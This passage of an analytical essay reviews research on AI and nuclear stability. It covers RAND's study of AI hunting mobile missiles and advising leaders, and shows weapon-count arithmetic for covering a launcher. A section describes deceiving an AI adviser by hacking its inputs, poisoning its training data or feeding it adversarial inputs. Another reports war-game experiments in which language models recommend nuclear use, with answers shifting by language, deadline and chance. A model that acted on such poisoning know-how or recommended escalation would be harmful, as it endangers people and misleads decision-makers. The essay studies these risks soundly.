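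An attacker has to find a launcher and hit it before it drives away. AI can help a lot with finding it, by searching images and combining data from many sensors. Hitting it also depends on the speed of the weapon and the size of the explosion.

Geist and Lohn used modeling by two other RAND researchers, Brien Alkire and Jim Powers, to show how many weapons an attacker would need to cover everywhere that one launcher might have reached.

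| Weapon | Weapons needed for one launcher |
|---|---|
| W88 warhead, 475 kilotons, ten-minute flight on a Trident II missile | 3 |
| W76 warhead, 100 kilotons | 5 |
| Nuclear cruise missile, 30 or 200 kilotons, fired from nearby | 1 or 2 |

The W88 is about 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the attacker would still need three for each launcher. Attacking 100 launchers would take 300, or about three quarters of the W88s the United States ever built. From very close range, with flight times of a few minutes, even conventional weapons might work. That possibility makes the threat more believable, because a government would be much more willing to start a conventional attack than a nuclear one.

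RAND did not publish the model, so outsiders cannot check its assumptions, but the geometry is simple enough to illustrate with made-up numbers. Suppose an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when it fires, and the launcher then drives off in an unknown direction at 30 km/h. Ten minutes later, it could be anywhere within 5 km of where it started. If each weapon destroys everything within 2.5 km, the attacker needs seven weapons to cover that circle. After two minutes, the circle has a radius of 1 km, and one weapon is enough.

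In general, for a launcher moving at speed *v*, a delay of *t* and a weapon with a destructive radius of *r*, the attacker needs at least (*vt*/*r*)² weapons. For a ten-minute delay the formula gives four, but the attacker actually needs seven because circles cannot cover a larger circle without overlapping. For a 30-minute delay, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, the attacker needs at least 36. A short flight greatly helps the attacker because the number of weapons needed rises with the square of the delay.

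Better AI for finding the launcher would not reduce these numbers, because the example already assumes that the attacker knows its exact starting position. The example ignores lakes and dense forests, which shrink the area to cover because a heavy truck cannot drive through them. It also ignores that a weapon might receive new information in flight, in which case the delay that matters is the time since the last update. Geist and Lohn expected weapons to get better at changing course, but thought the weapons would need extremely sophisticated guidance on their final approach to reduce the numbers by much. AI could contribute to such guidance, so flight time may limit future attackers less than it limits present ones.

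The attacker also has to keep track of the launcher until it fires. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) discusses a claim that satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes could track launchers with help from drones and other aircraft. The launcher in the example above could travel 12 km between passes, so much would depend on the aircraft, which would have to survive over enemy territory.

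Published models also suggest that an attacker would have difficulty tracking mobile missiles. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, concluded that China's DF-31 missiles might not survive an attack by the huge American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed system of radar satellites could track them continuously. MacDonald, in *Hide and Seek* (2021), simulated radar satellites in more detail and found that tracking would require at least 50 and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The other side could defeat the system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available. Lalwani gave netting over roads and decoy trucks as examples.

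### Keeping weapons at a distance

An attacker close enough to hit mobile launchers might have only a few minutes to do so, and would be under pressure to strike. The country with the launchers would be alarmed by such forces near its borders and might feel that it had to fire its missiles before they were destroyed. Geist and Lohn therefore suggested verifiable agreements to keep weapons capable of such strikes a certain distance away.

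Later in 2018, Acton, Li and Zhao made a similar proposal in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*. They suggested that Russia and the United States agree not to gather large numbers of ships and aircraft with cruise missiles within range of each other's strategic targets without giving notice and an explanation.

Agreements on distance limits would be useful against some threats but may not address the most effective attack. Many cruise missiles fly at about 15 km a minute, so to hit within two minutes they must be launched within about 30 km of the target. Russian and Chinese launchers can hide hundreds of kilometers inland, too far for a ship's cruise missiles to reach in that time. The attacker would need bombers or drones overhead, or weapons its agents had already hidden in the country. Inspectors could count ships and aircraft at bases but would have trouble finding a few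 drones in a warehouse.

### The danger of a system that only seems to work

The study's central claim is that a tracking system can be destabilizing even if it doesn't work. A country that feared such a system could build more missiles or prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors reported an attack. In a crisis it might even strike first, before it lost the ability to retaliate. The rival would see these preparations and become more alarmed.

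Geist and Lohn added that a nearly effective system "might be even more dangerous than one that already works". This is true only if a country that knew it could be disarmed would give in without a fight. That country might instead fire its missiles in desperation, or its rival might use its advantage. The more modest claim, that an unreliable system can still cause a war, is more convincing.

RAND's best evidence is Russia's Status-6, an underwater drone shown on television in 2015. A briefing slide showed a giant torpedo with a small nuclear reactor, a range of up to 10,000 km and a top speed of up to 185 km/h. It was supposed to carry an enormous nuclear warhead to the American coast after an American attack on Russia. Because communicating underwater is difficult, it would have to find its own way around defenses, and Russian press reports said it used AI to do this.

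Russia probably designed Status-6 to guarantee retaliation, but it alarmed many Western observers, who saw it as a doomsday weapon. Russia now calls it Poseidon, and Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Horowitz (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that people still disagree about whether the system exists and how close it is to deployment.

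Russia also returned to a type of missile it had planned to abandon. The Sarmat is a large missile with several warheads, based in a silo that would probably not survive an attack without additional defenses. Geist and Lohn thought Russian leaders had lost confidence in their mobile missiles and now meant to launch during an attack rather than after it. Doing so would leave little time to discover that a warning was false.

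These decisions show that a country can change its nuclear forces because it fears for its missiles, but not how much of that fear was about AI. Russian leaders also worried about American missile defenses and precise conventional weapons. Missile defense is a good precedent for the argument about perception, because the Soviet Union developed ways to defeat the defenses Reagan had proposed even though no working system existed.

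Horowitz expects the gap between what people believe AI can do and what it can do to change over time. People often overestimate a new technology and later trust it too little, even after it has improved. This fits the workshop participants' view that the riskiest period would come just after AI made something new possible. Horowitz also argues that countries confident in their second-strike forces are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test such arguments.

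Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that showed, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. No country can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, so some doubt would always remain. But an attacker has to be almost sure that its system works, while a defender may panic if it thinks the system has a modest chance of working. The defender would be calmer if it knew about the attacker's doubts, but it usually has no way to learn of them.

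### The case for the hider

The Subversionists answered that a defender could restore its confidence by deceiving the attacker's AI, for instance with the subtle image changes that already fooled neural networks in 2017. Countries have long used simpler tricks, such as dummy tanks and aircraft.

But secret countermeasures have a weakness as a deterrent. If a defender finds a flaw in the attacker's system and keeps quiet about it, the attacker may still trust the system and strike. If the defender reveals the flaw, the attacker can fix it. Decoys and extra launchers deter better because they hinder even an attacker who knows they exist.

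Geist developed the case for the hider in a book, *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023). In a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University writes that Geist gives two reasons why better computers will not "lift the fog of war".

Data may be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. An analyst needs some theory about which data to trust, and more data of uncertain quality will not necessarily provide one.

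The other reason is computational. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could produce the same sensor readings. Additional data rule out some of these arrangements but also give the computer more to fit together. Geist argues that this work can grow faster than any supply of computing power, so a calculation that would eventually identify every launcher could take far too long to be useful in a war.

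Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This is an important limit on Geist's argument, since computers do well on many problems that are intractable in the worst case. But a country hiding its missiles will try to make the attacker's problem as hard as it can, and an approximate answer that misses one submarine is not good enough for a disarming strike.

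Geist's most persuasive point may be that defenders will respond. When radar made bombers visible, air forces learned to fly low and jam the signals. The defender also knows its own launchers better than anyone else and can test its tricks on them in advance. Geist thinks AI could help the hider more than the seeker. In a review, Karadeniz (2025) describes "fog-of-war machines" as one of the most inventive ideas in Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*.

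Lin quotes several analysts who disagree and expect AI and abundant sensors to expose mobile missiles and submarines. One is Paul Bracken, whose 2020 report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, described mobile missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. If so, neither the hiders nor the searchers are likely to win permanently, but one side could be ahead for several years. Winter-Levy said the US Navy had such a lead between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking noisy Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

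Past predictions are a reason to be skeptical of claims that hiding missiles will soon be impossible. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That period has ended, and militaries can still hide mobile launchers.

### Nuclear fears in a conventional war

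A country may fear for its nuclear weapons even if nobody is looking for them. Acton and his co-authors use the term entanglement for the ways nuclear and conventional forces affect each other. Some Chinese missiles have nuclear and conventional versions that look alike, and the DF-26 can reportedly carry either kind of warhead. Russian early-warning radars are used to detect nuclear attacks and also to track objects in space.

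In a conventional war, the United States might attack such a radar to protect its satellites. Russian leaders could take this as the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. A hunt for Chinese attack submarines might look like a hunt for the ones that carry nuclear missiles. American leaders, in turn, might expect a nuclear attack if China or Russia destroyed American early-warning satellites to help conventional missiles get past defenses.

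The work of Acton and colleagues, which is not mainly about AI, strengthens the RAND argument about perception. An AI system that tracks conventional missile trucks could probably track nuclear ones too, and its owner would struggle to prove that it was meant only for the conventional ones. Because relations among the three countries were poor, Acton and colleagues thought the only realistic way to start was with unilateral steps, such as making leaders aware that an enemy could misread their attacks.

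### Have nuclear forces become easier to find?

Recent wars provide some evidence that they have, at least for weapons on land, but they do not show that AI was the reason.

The closest case to a hunt for nuclear launchers is Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. It attributes Israel's success to years of spying, precise weapons and drones smuggled into Iran.

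Even if the Israeli figure is right, about two thirds of the launchers survived. That result was useful against conventional missiles but would have been disastrous against nuclear ones. The United States also struggled to establish what Iran had left after further strikes in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reported in November that Iran might have up to 2,500 missiles and that officials found the exact number hard to track. According to Ben Ari (2026), on the Israeli news site ynet, American intelligence estimated that this was at least half of the pre-war stock. These figures count missiles, including those in storage, so they are not directly comparable with the number of launchers.

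Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers the same month is weaker evidence about whether weapons can stay hidden, because the bombers were parked in the open. Ukraine launched small drones from trucks inside Russia and, according to CSIS, hit about 40 aircraft. Some experts thought the attack had damaged or destroyed up to 70% of the strategic bombers that were ready to fly. It showed how easily a cheap weapon could reach exposed bombers, but not that anyone had become better at finding hidden ones.

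China's mobile missiles look more vulnerable in CSIS calculations based on a 2020 model by the Chinese researcher Wu Riqiang. In these calculations, an American attack in the 2030s could leave China with at most 22 mobile launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads if its forces were on high alert, and very few if they were not. The estimates depend on assumed chances of detection, so they are not evidence that the United States can find the launchers today. Thirty warheads could destroy many American cities, and that threat would probably deter a president.

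The evidence suggests that submarines will remain hard to find. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined several technologies that might expose them, including quantum sensors and satellites. Only AI that helps pick out a submarine's sound from ocean noise improved detection, and it did so gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. This finding applies best to quiet submarines. CSIS thinks China's submarines are much noisier than American and Russian ones and probably could not survive.

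Pimpale (2026) makes the strongest opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The paper argues that finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI might then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors to disarm a rival that could not keep up.

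A tenfold saving would cut the cost of MacDonald's satellites from hundreds of billions of dollars to tens of billions, which the United States could afford. But such a saving looks difficult on Pimpale's own figures. At two rocket companies, 31% to 51% of spending goes to producing goods and services, and the rest to research and administration. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by only about half to two thirds. Production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70% to 80% to reach the tenfold saving. Pimpale expects part of that fall, because production involves engineers and components whose prices include a lot of research.

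Even with cheaper satellites, an attacker would still have to overcome the defender's countermeasures. A defender with weaker AI can hide its launchers under nets, build decoys and move the launchers on cloudy nights, although radar works through clouds. The defender might fall behind if the attacker's technology improved within months, because new submarines and launchers take years to build.

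## RAND on AI as an adviser in a nuclear crisis

AI could affect a nuclear crisis by advising leaders, even if it did not find missiles or control weapons. This is the other case that Geist and Lohn covered in detail in their RAND study. They considered a decision support system, which is software that advises decision-makers but does not carry out their decisions. It might estimate how a rival would respond to a blockade or whether signs of an attack are genuine.

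Geist and Lohn thought governments were unlikely to let AI control launchers directly. But they expected it to gain influence "eventually or gradually" over decisions about going to war, escalating and even launching. In 2018, officials already used computer simulations and data analysis to inform their choices, so AI could become influential without anyone deciding that it should.

### How trust could outrun the evidence

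The harmful scenario starts with AI systems that play games well. After AlphaGo, DeepMind was working on AI for StarCraft, a computer game in which players build bases, manage supplies and fight. Geist and Lohn thought that by 2040 an AI system might play parts of military war games better than any person. Commanders who had seen this would probably rate its advice at least as highly as their human advisers'.

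Everyday use would add to leaders' confidence in AI. People who let software plan their routes and answer simple emails get used to following it. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, but others easily could. The split seemed to be generational, and the more comfortable generation would be in charge by 2040.

The forecast about games came true early, in 2019, when DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active StarCraft II players. But a program can learn from the results of millions of StarCraft games, whereas no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war. Designers would therefore have to train and test a nuclear adviser on exercises and simulations, which contain assumptions about how leaders behave.

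Geist and Lohn acknowledged that human advisers also lack real experience of nuclear war. An AI adviser may still be more dangerous, because its victories in games could lead people to trust it more than they should. Human advisers also tend to disagree with one another, which helps a leader see that the answer is uncertain.

The participants RAND called Complacents had a different reason not to worry. They thought judging escalation takes such broad understanding that a computer better at it than people would be better than people at almost everything. This was more reassuring in 2018 than it is now, when one model can do many kinds of expert work. Lohn and Geist themselves wrote in the *Bulletin* that dependable machine strategists were "still far off", but they worried that governments would be tempted to use them before they were dependable.

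A recent incident shows how AI-assisted advice can mislead a military. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to act, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst had used AI to produce the report, and it was entirely false. The military planned to board the ship, and planes were in the air before anyone discovered the error, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). One of CNN's sources thought the incident "almost started a war".

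Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust what an automated system reports and overlook problems it does not flag. That may be right, but how the analyst used AI is not publicly known. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always hidden their uncertainty. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the data came from.

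However, an experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. This is encouraging about trained officers, but an experiment cannot reproduce the pressure of a nuclear crisis. In the United States, the person acting on the advice would also be the president, a civilian who may have had no such training.

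### Ways to deceive an adviser

Nearly everyone involved with navigation software wants the driver to arrive, but a rival in a nuclear crisis has every reason to make an AI adviser fail. Geist and Lohn described three general ways to do this.

A rival could hack the computer without changing the AI itself, since altering the input data or the text on the display could be enough.

It could also corrupt the training data, for instance by planting false examples in public sources. A government might even move its missiles during routine exercises for years to teach the system that such movements are harmless.

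Finally, a rival could deceive a finished system through its inputs, as researchers had already done with images. In a crisis the inputs would be troop movements and public statements, which are harder to arrange than pixels. But the rival would not need access to the system, so guarding the computer would not prevent the deception.

The Subversionists warned that a rival might be tempted to strike first if it thought it could fool the AI. It might believe, for example, that the AI would classify a certain pattern of launches as safe. If the rival was wrong, its strike would start a nuclear war that a more cautious view of the AI would have prevented.

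In RAND's case about hidden missiles, the danger came mainly from a rival that overestimated the AI. With an AI adviser, the owner can overestimate the system too, and a rival may be dangerous because it underestimates the system. Testing can reduce the owner's error, but only for the tricks that the testers think of. Publishing the results might discourage a rival, but it would also show the rival where to look for flaws.

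### The 1983 false alarm and the case for better warning

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning center when satellites indicated an American missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov judged the alarm false because a real first strike would probably have involved far more than five missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. U.S.-Soviet relations were very poor, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

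Geist and Lohn used the Petrov incident as an argument for AI, because the mistake came from the machine and a better machine might not have made it. People often cite the same incident as an argument for keeping humans in charge. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also suggests that AI could improve how today's American warning systems, which are already partly automated, process and verify information.

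A hypothetical example shows how much reducing false alarms might help. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 101 is real. Cutting false alarms tenfold raises this to one in 11, so an officer should still assume that an alarm is false.

In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in 1,000 a day. With the original system, ten alarms in 11 would then be real, so leaders would have good reason to believe the alarm. Better technology would help most here, because the tenfold improvement cuts the share of false alarms from one in 11 to one in 101. The same signal can also mean different things in different circumstances, so an adviser that sees only sensor data lacks essential information.

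Better intelligence could also help in calmer times. If no country could prepare an attack in secret, allies would feel safer and the United States might need fewer nuclear weapons to reassure them. Its rivals would then have less to fear. Geist and Lohn thought this could become a virtuous circle, but only if all sides had equally good intelligence, had no aggressive plans and were right to trust their systems. Few pairs of rivals meet even one of these conditions. A country that thought it could predict its rival's reactions might also take more risks.

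### Sharing the adviser with a rival

The most unusual idea in the study is that a country could give its rival a copy of its advisory system. Each side could then see what the system would recommend in response to a given move. Geist and Lohn thought this might make miscalculation "nearly impossible".

They also saw that the rival could push up to the point at which the system recommended force, and could search its copy for flaws. They replied that a country should assume its enemy will obtain the system anyway and design it to be safe even then. Cryptographers follow the same rule, but an encryption system stays safe because its users still have a secret key, and a shared adviser has no obvious equivalent.

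Sharing also reveals only the machine's advice, which a president can ignore, so the rival would still have to guess what the president will do. Sharing might work better for narrower tasks, such as checking whether both countries are obeying a treaty. One group at RAND's third workshop went much further and suggested, as a provocation, an AI system that would monitor an arms control agreement and rule on violations without human input.

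### Why the first years may be the worst

The workshop participants expected a new AI capability to be most dangerous at first because people would not yet know how the system might fail, and rivals might misunderstand what it could do. With time, engineers could fix faults and users could learn its limits, until it made fewer errors than the people it replaced. If this happened in peacetime, a government could wait until the system was reliable before depending on it.

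This account is sensible for technologies that change slowly, such as missiles or radar, but it fits AI less well. AI companies now replace their best models within months, and a new version may fail in different ways from the old one. An armed force that kept updating its adviser might never leave the risky period, while one that kept an old version would worry about falling behind. Governments can reduce the problem by using a new model for low-stakes work first, but success there is the kind of evidence that Geist and Lohn warned against trusting too much.

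### Advice, delegation and automatic launch

In the last years of the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could order retaliation. Geist and Lohn recount that the Soviets reportedly considered a fully automatic system, nicknamed the "Dead Hand", which was a more extreme form of automation than RAND's adviser. If it lost contact with the political leadership after an attack, it would have launched the surviving missiles without human approval.

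They apparently rejected it in favor of Perimetr, which would automatically pass launch authority to officers in the field, who would still have to decide whether to launch. Russian media say that Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI, but outsiders cannot check this.

These systems show three levels of automation. An adviser influences a decision that the national leader still makes. Perimetr gives the decision to an officer once certain conditions hold. The Dead Hand would have automated the decision entirely.

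The levels differ less in practice than in theory. An officer using Perimetr would have lost contact with the leadership and would depend heavily on the system for information about the outside world. The officer might therefore have less real control than a president with an AI adviser and several other sources of information. Petrov was useful in 1983 because he had other evidence and enough time to think about it. A person without either may simply approve what the machine suggests.

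Perimetr may also have given Soviet leaders less reason to fire at the first warning, because it assured them of retaliation. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later defended it on these grounds. But the Soviet government kept the system secret, so it could not deter the United States from attacking.

### How other studies saw automation

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green covered a wider range of systems in their 2019 paper, including unmanned vehicles that could carry nuclear weapons. The history of Perimetr fits their view, which Horowitz still holds, that countries take more risks with automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. In RAND's case, by contrast, leaders would rely on the adviser because they trusted AI. Horowitz and his colleagues also thought that good automation could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

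The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) spent two years on the subject and held workshops in Europe, Asia and the United States. In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) expected nuclear forces to adopt AI slowly. They thought AI could weaken deterrence if it strengthened a dominant country, but could restore the balance if it helped a weaker one.

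According to the SIPRI study, it is also hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear war, and political tension, poor communication and unclear signals would matter at least as much. This does not undermine RAND's argument, because its scenarios all begin with a crisis between distrustful rivals. But it suggests that a telephone line between two governments may prevent more wars than better algorithms would.

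### Language models in simulated crises

The AI adviser RAND considered did not exist in 2017, so nobody could test it. Researchers can now ask language models to recommend moves in invented crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in war games between fictional countries, in rare cases to nuclear use. That same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

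In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. In each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models played 21 games with 329 turns. Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, featured in 95% of the games, and threats of larger strikes in 76%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that a random "accident" built into the game raised to the maximum. No model made a concession, even when losing.

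GPT-5.2's behavior is the most relevant to RAND's argument. In games without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every match against another model. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its matches. An official who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought it was a cautious adviser. The deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

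The experiment's main weakness is its rules. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so restraint was often a losing strategy. The 95% figure therefore partly measures how well the models responded to these incentives. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether people would have been more careful.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether language affects a model's recommendation. Nine models advised a country that could destroy a defenseless opponent, with 30 runs for each combination of model, scenario and language. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

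In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. These rates are little evidence of what would happen in a real crisis, because Touchent presented the task as a board game, told the models to win and made launching a certain victory with no retaliation. The effect of language matters more, because the choice of language should be irrelevant to the decision.

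The largest experiment produced much lower rates of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight American and Chinese models 151 expert-written scenarios, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

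| Experiment | Models | Size | Nuclear escalation | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical use in 95% of games | None |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per combination | Launches in 0% to 100% of runs | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers | Use in under 2% of escalation answers, threats in 8% to 22% | None |

The gap between 2% and 95% arises partly because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two decisions per turn. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, and each decision was independent, about 47% of games of that length would include nuclear use at least once. Even a low rate per decision can therefore be alarming when a crisis requires many decisions. The rules of Payne's game probably account for much of the rest of the gap.

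Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, but it is harder to defend giving different answers to the same question.

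In this study, a model could not ask for more information or send a private message to the other side, both of which a real adviser might suggest. The study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would be more consistent. None of the three experiments tested the strongest models of December 2026 or measured whether leaders would follow the advice.

The experiments support one part of RAND's argument better than the rest by showing that a model's advice can depend on deadlines, wording, language and chance. Good performance in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. The experiments do not establish how often a real advisory system would recommend nuclear war.

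### What governments have promised

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement that did not provide for inspections or define human control. The two leaders also gave up little by making it. As Geist and Lohn had noted, American and Soviet officials never wanted to hand launch decisions to computers, partly because they wanted to keep that power for themselves.

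According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have now made some commitment of this kind: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

Most of these promises would permit RAND's adviser, because a human would still give the order. The American policy of 2022 also covers some of the work before the order, because it promises to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But a human analyst was also in the loop when the US military prepared to board the Chinese ship.

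Automation may also become more tempting. Payne cites experiments that Schwartz and Horowitz published in 2025, which found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them. A leader who has given up some control cannot easily back down. A weak country that worries about looking irresolute might find automation attractive, whatever it has said in public.

Recent proposals try to make the promises more concrete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that countries are already bringing AI into nuclear systems without adequate safeguards, and calls for safety reviews in every nuclear-armed country. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One could be a rule that no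 leader may act on an AI warning until it is confirmed by a source that doesn't depend on the same software or sensors, such as the ground radar Petrov had.

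## Accidents and loss of control in the security studies and the safety literature

*Technology Roulette*, Danzig's 2018 report for CNAS, is the fullest account of safety in the security studies. It is mainly about the mistakes armed forces make with machines they only partly understand, which Danzig thought far more likely than a hostile AI. He also questioned how much protection a human in control provides. Several nuclear-armed governments have since promised to keep a human in control of launch decisions.

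### Superiority and security

The United States tries to have better military technology than any rival, partly because a superior force deters attacks. Danzig accepted this in his CNAS report but called deterrence "a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". An enemy's fear of American weapons does not prevent accidents such as those caused by software faults.

Danzig expected accidents, emergent effects and sabotage from technologies that are new, complex and opaque and that interact with one another. An emergent effect is an unplanned result of several parts interacting, even if each part works as designed. Complexity also helps saboteurs, because a planted fault is hard to spot in a system that nobody fully understands.

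Danzig argues that superiority makes this worse because it rarely lasts. Rivals copy a new technology, often with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets. As more countries adopt automated systems, the number of possible interactions grows quickly, from one pair with two countries to 36 pairs with nine.

Danzig also thought that nobody could estimate these risks reliably. The report did not advise officials to give up superiority, but without some estimate of the risk they cannot easily decide which new weapons are worth having.

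### The historical evidence

The clearest examples of accidents come from the nuclear age. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), which mixes an interview with Danzig and examples from other sources, includes the Castle Bravo test of 1954. The bomb's designers were leading experts with plenty of time to think, but they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. As a result, the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the roughly six they expected, and fallout contaminated more than 600 people.

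Danzig cited August 1914 as an example of the failure of a whole system. The great powers had never before used railways, telegraphs and mass mobilization together on such a scale, and each government felt pressure to move before its enemies did. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, the generals replied that changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

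Hermann von Staab, who had headed the German army's railway division, later wrote a book arguing that the railways could have sent most of the army east. If Staab was right, the technology was less rigid than the generals believed. The case still supports Danzig's argument, because a leader who depends on a complicated system has to rely on what its operators say about it.

Danzig's third main example was digital information systems. Governments and companies came to depend on computers before anyone had made them secure, and securing them afterward has been costly and incomplete. Danzig concluded that engineers have to build safety measures into a technology while they are designing it.

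One country's mistakes can harm others. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) mentions pathogens that escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government. In 2017, a National Security Agency hacking tool helped spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted British hospitals.

These cases show that governments lose control of what they make, but not how often, because a list of failures leaves out the complex systems that worked. Commercial aviation became far safer as airliners became more complex, largely because investigators published the causes of crashes and the industry learned from them. Armed forces have fewer chances to learn this way, since they rarely fight major wars and they keep many of their failures secret.

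### Why oversight and design may not be enough

A commander in a modern war sees little of it directly. Computers combine data from radar, satellites and drones and show the result on a screen. The person with the final say relies on that display to make decisions, so they cannot serve as an independent check on the computers.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air defense system mistook a British jet for an enemy, its crew did not override it in time, and the missile killed both airmen. The US Army then took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) looked to the system's history for lessons about newer autonomous weapons. NTI (2025) describes a similar worry among its science advisers that a human in the loop might be necessary for nuclear security but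 insufficient, because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on.

Danzig recommended more "red teams", outsiders who look for a system's flaws, and systems designed to fail less harmfully and recover faster. But testing cannot reveal every flaw, because an army meets some of its enemy's tactics for the first time in battle.

Danzig also suggested built-in off switches, like the one in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Stuxnet's developers had set it to stop spreading after a certain date, but by then it had infected unrelated computers in many countries, so an expiry date is a weak control on software that copies itself.

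In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Leveson (2019) gave design more credit, arguing that engineers had helped prevent a nuclear catastrophe by using conservative techniques and keeping software out of critical functions. The record partly supports this. The Pentagon lists 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, although a single switch may have prevented one in North Carolina in 1961.

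For now, Leveson recommends avoiding unnecessary complexity and using less technology. That is good advice for a nuclear command system, but it is hard to apply to AI, whose abilities come from large networks that engineers cannot fully interpret. An armed force can follow it only by keeping AI out of certain tasks.

### Helping a rival avoid accidents

If another country's accident can harm Americans, the United States has an interest in making its opponents' technology safer. Danzig called for agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties, and thought these would be the hardest steps.

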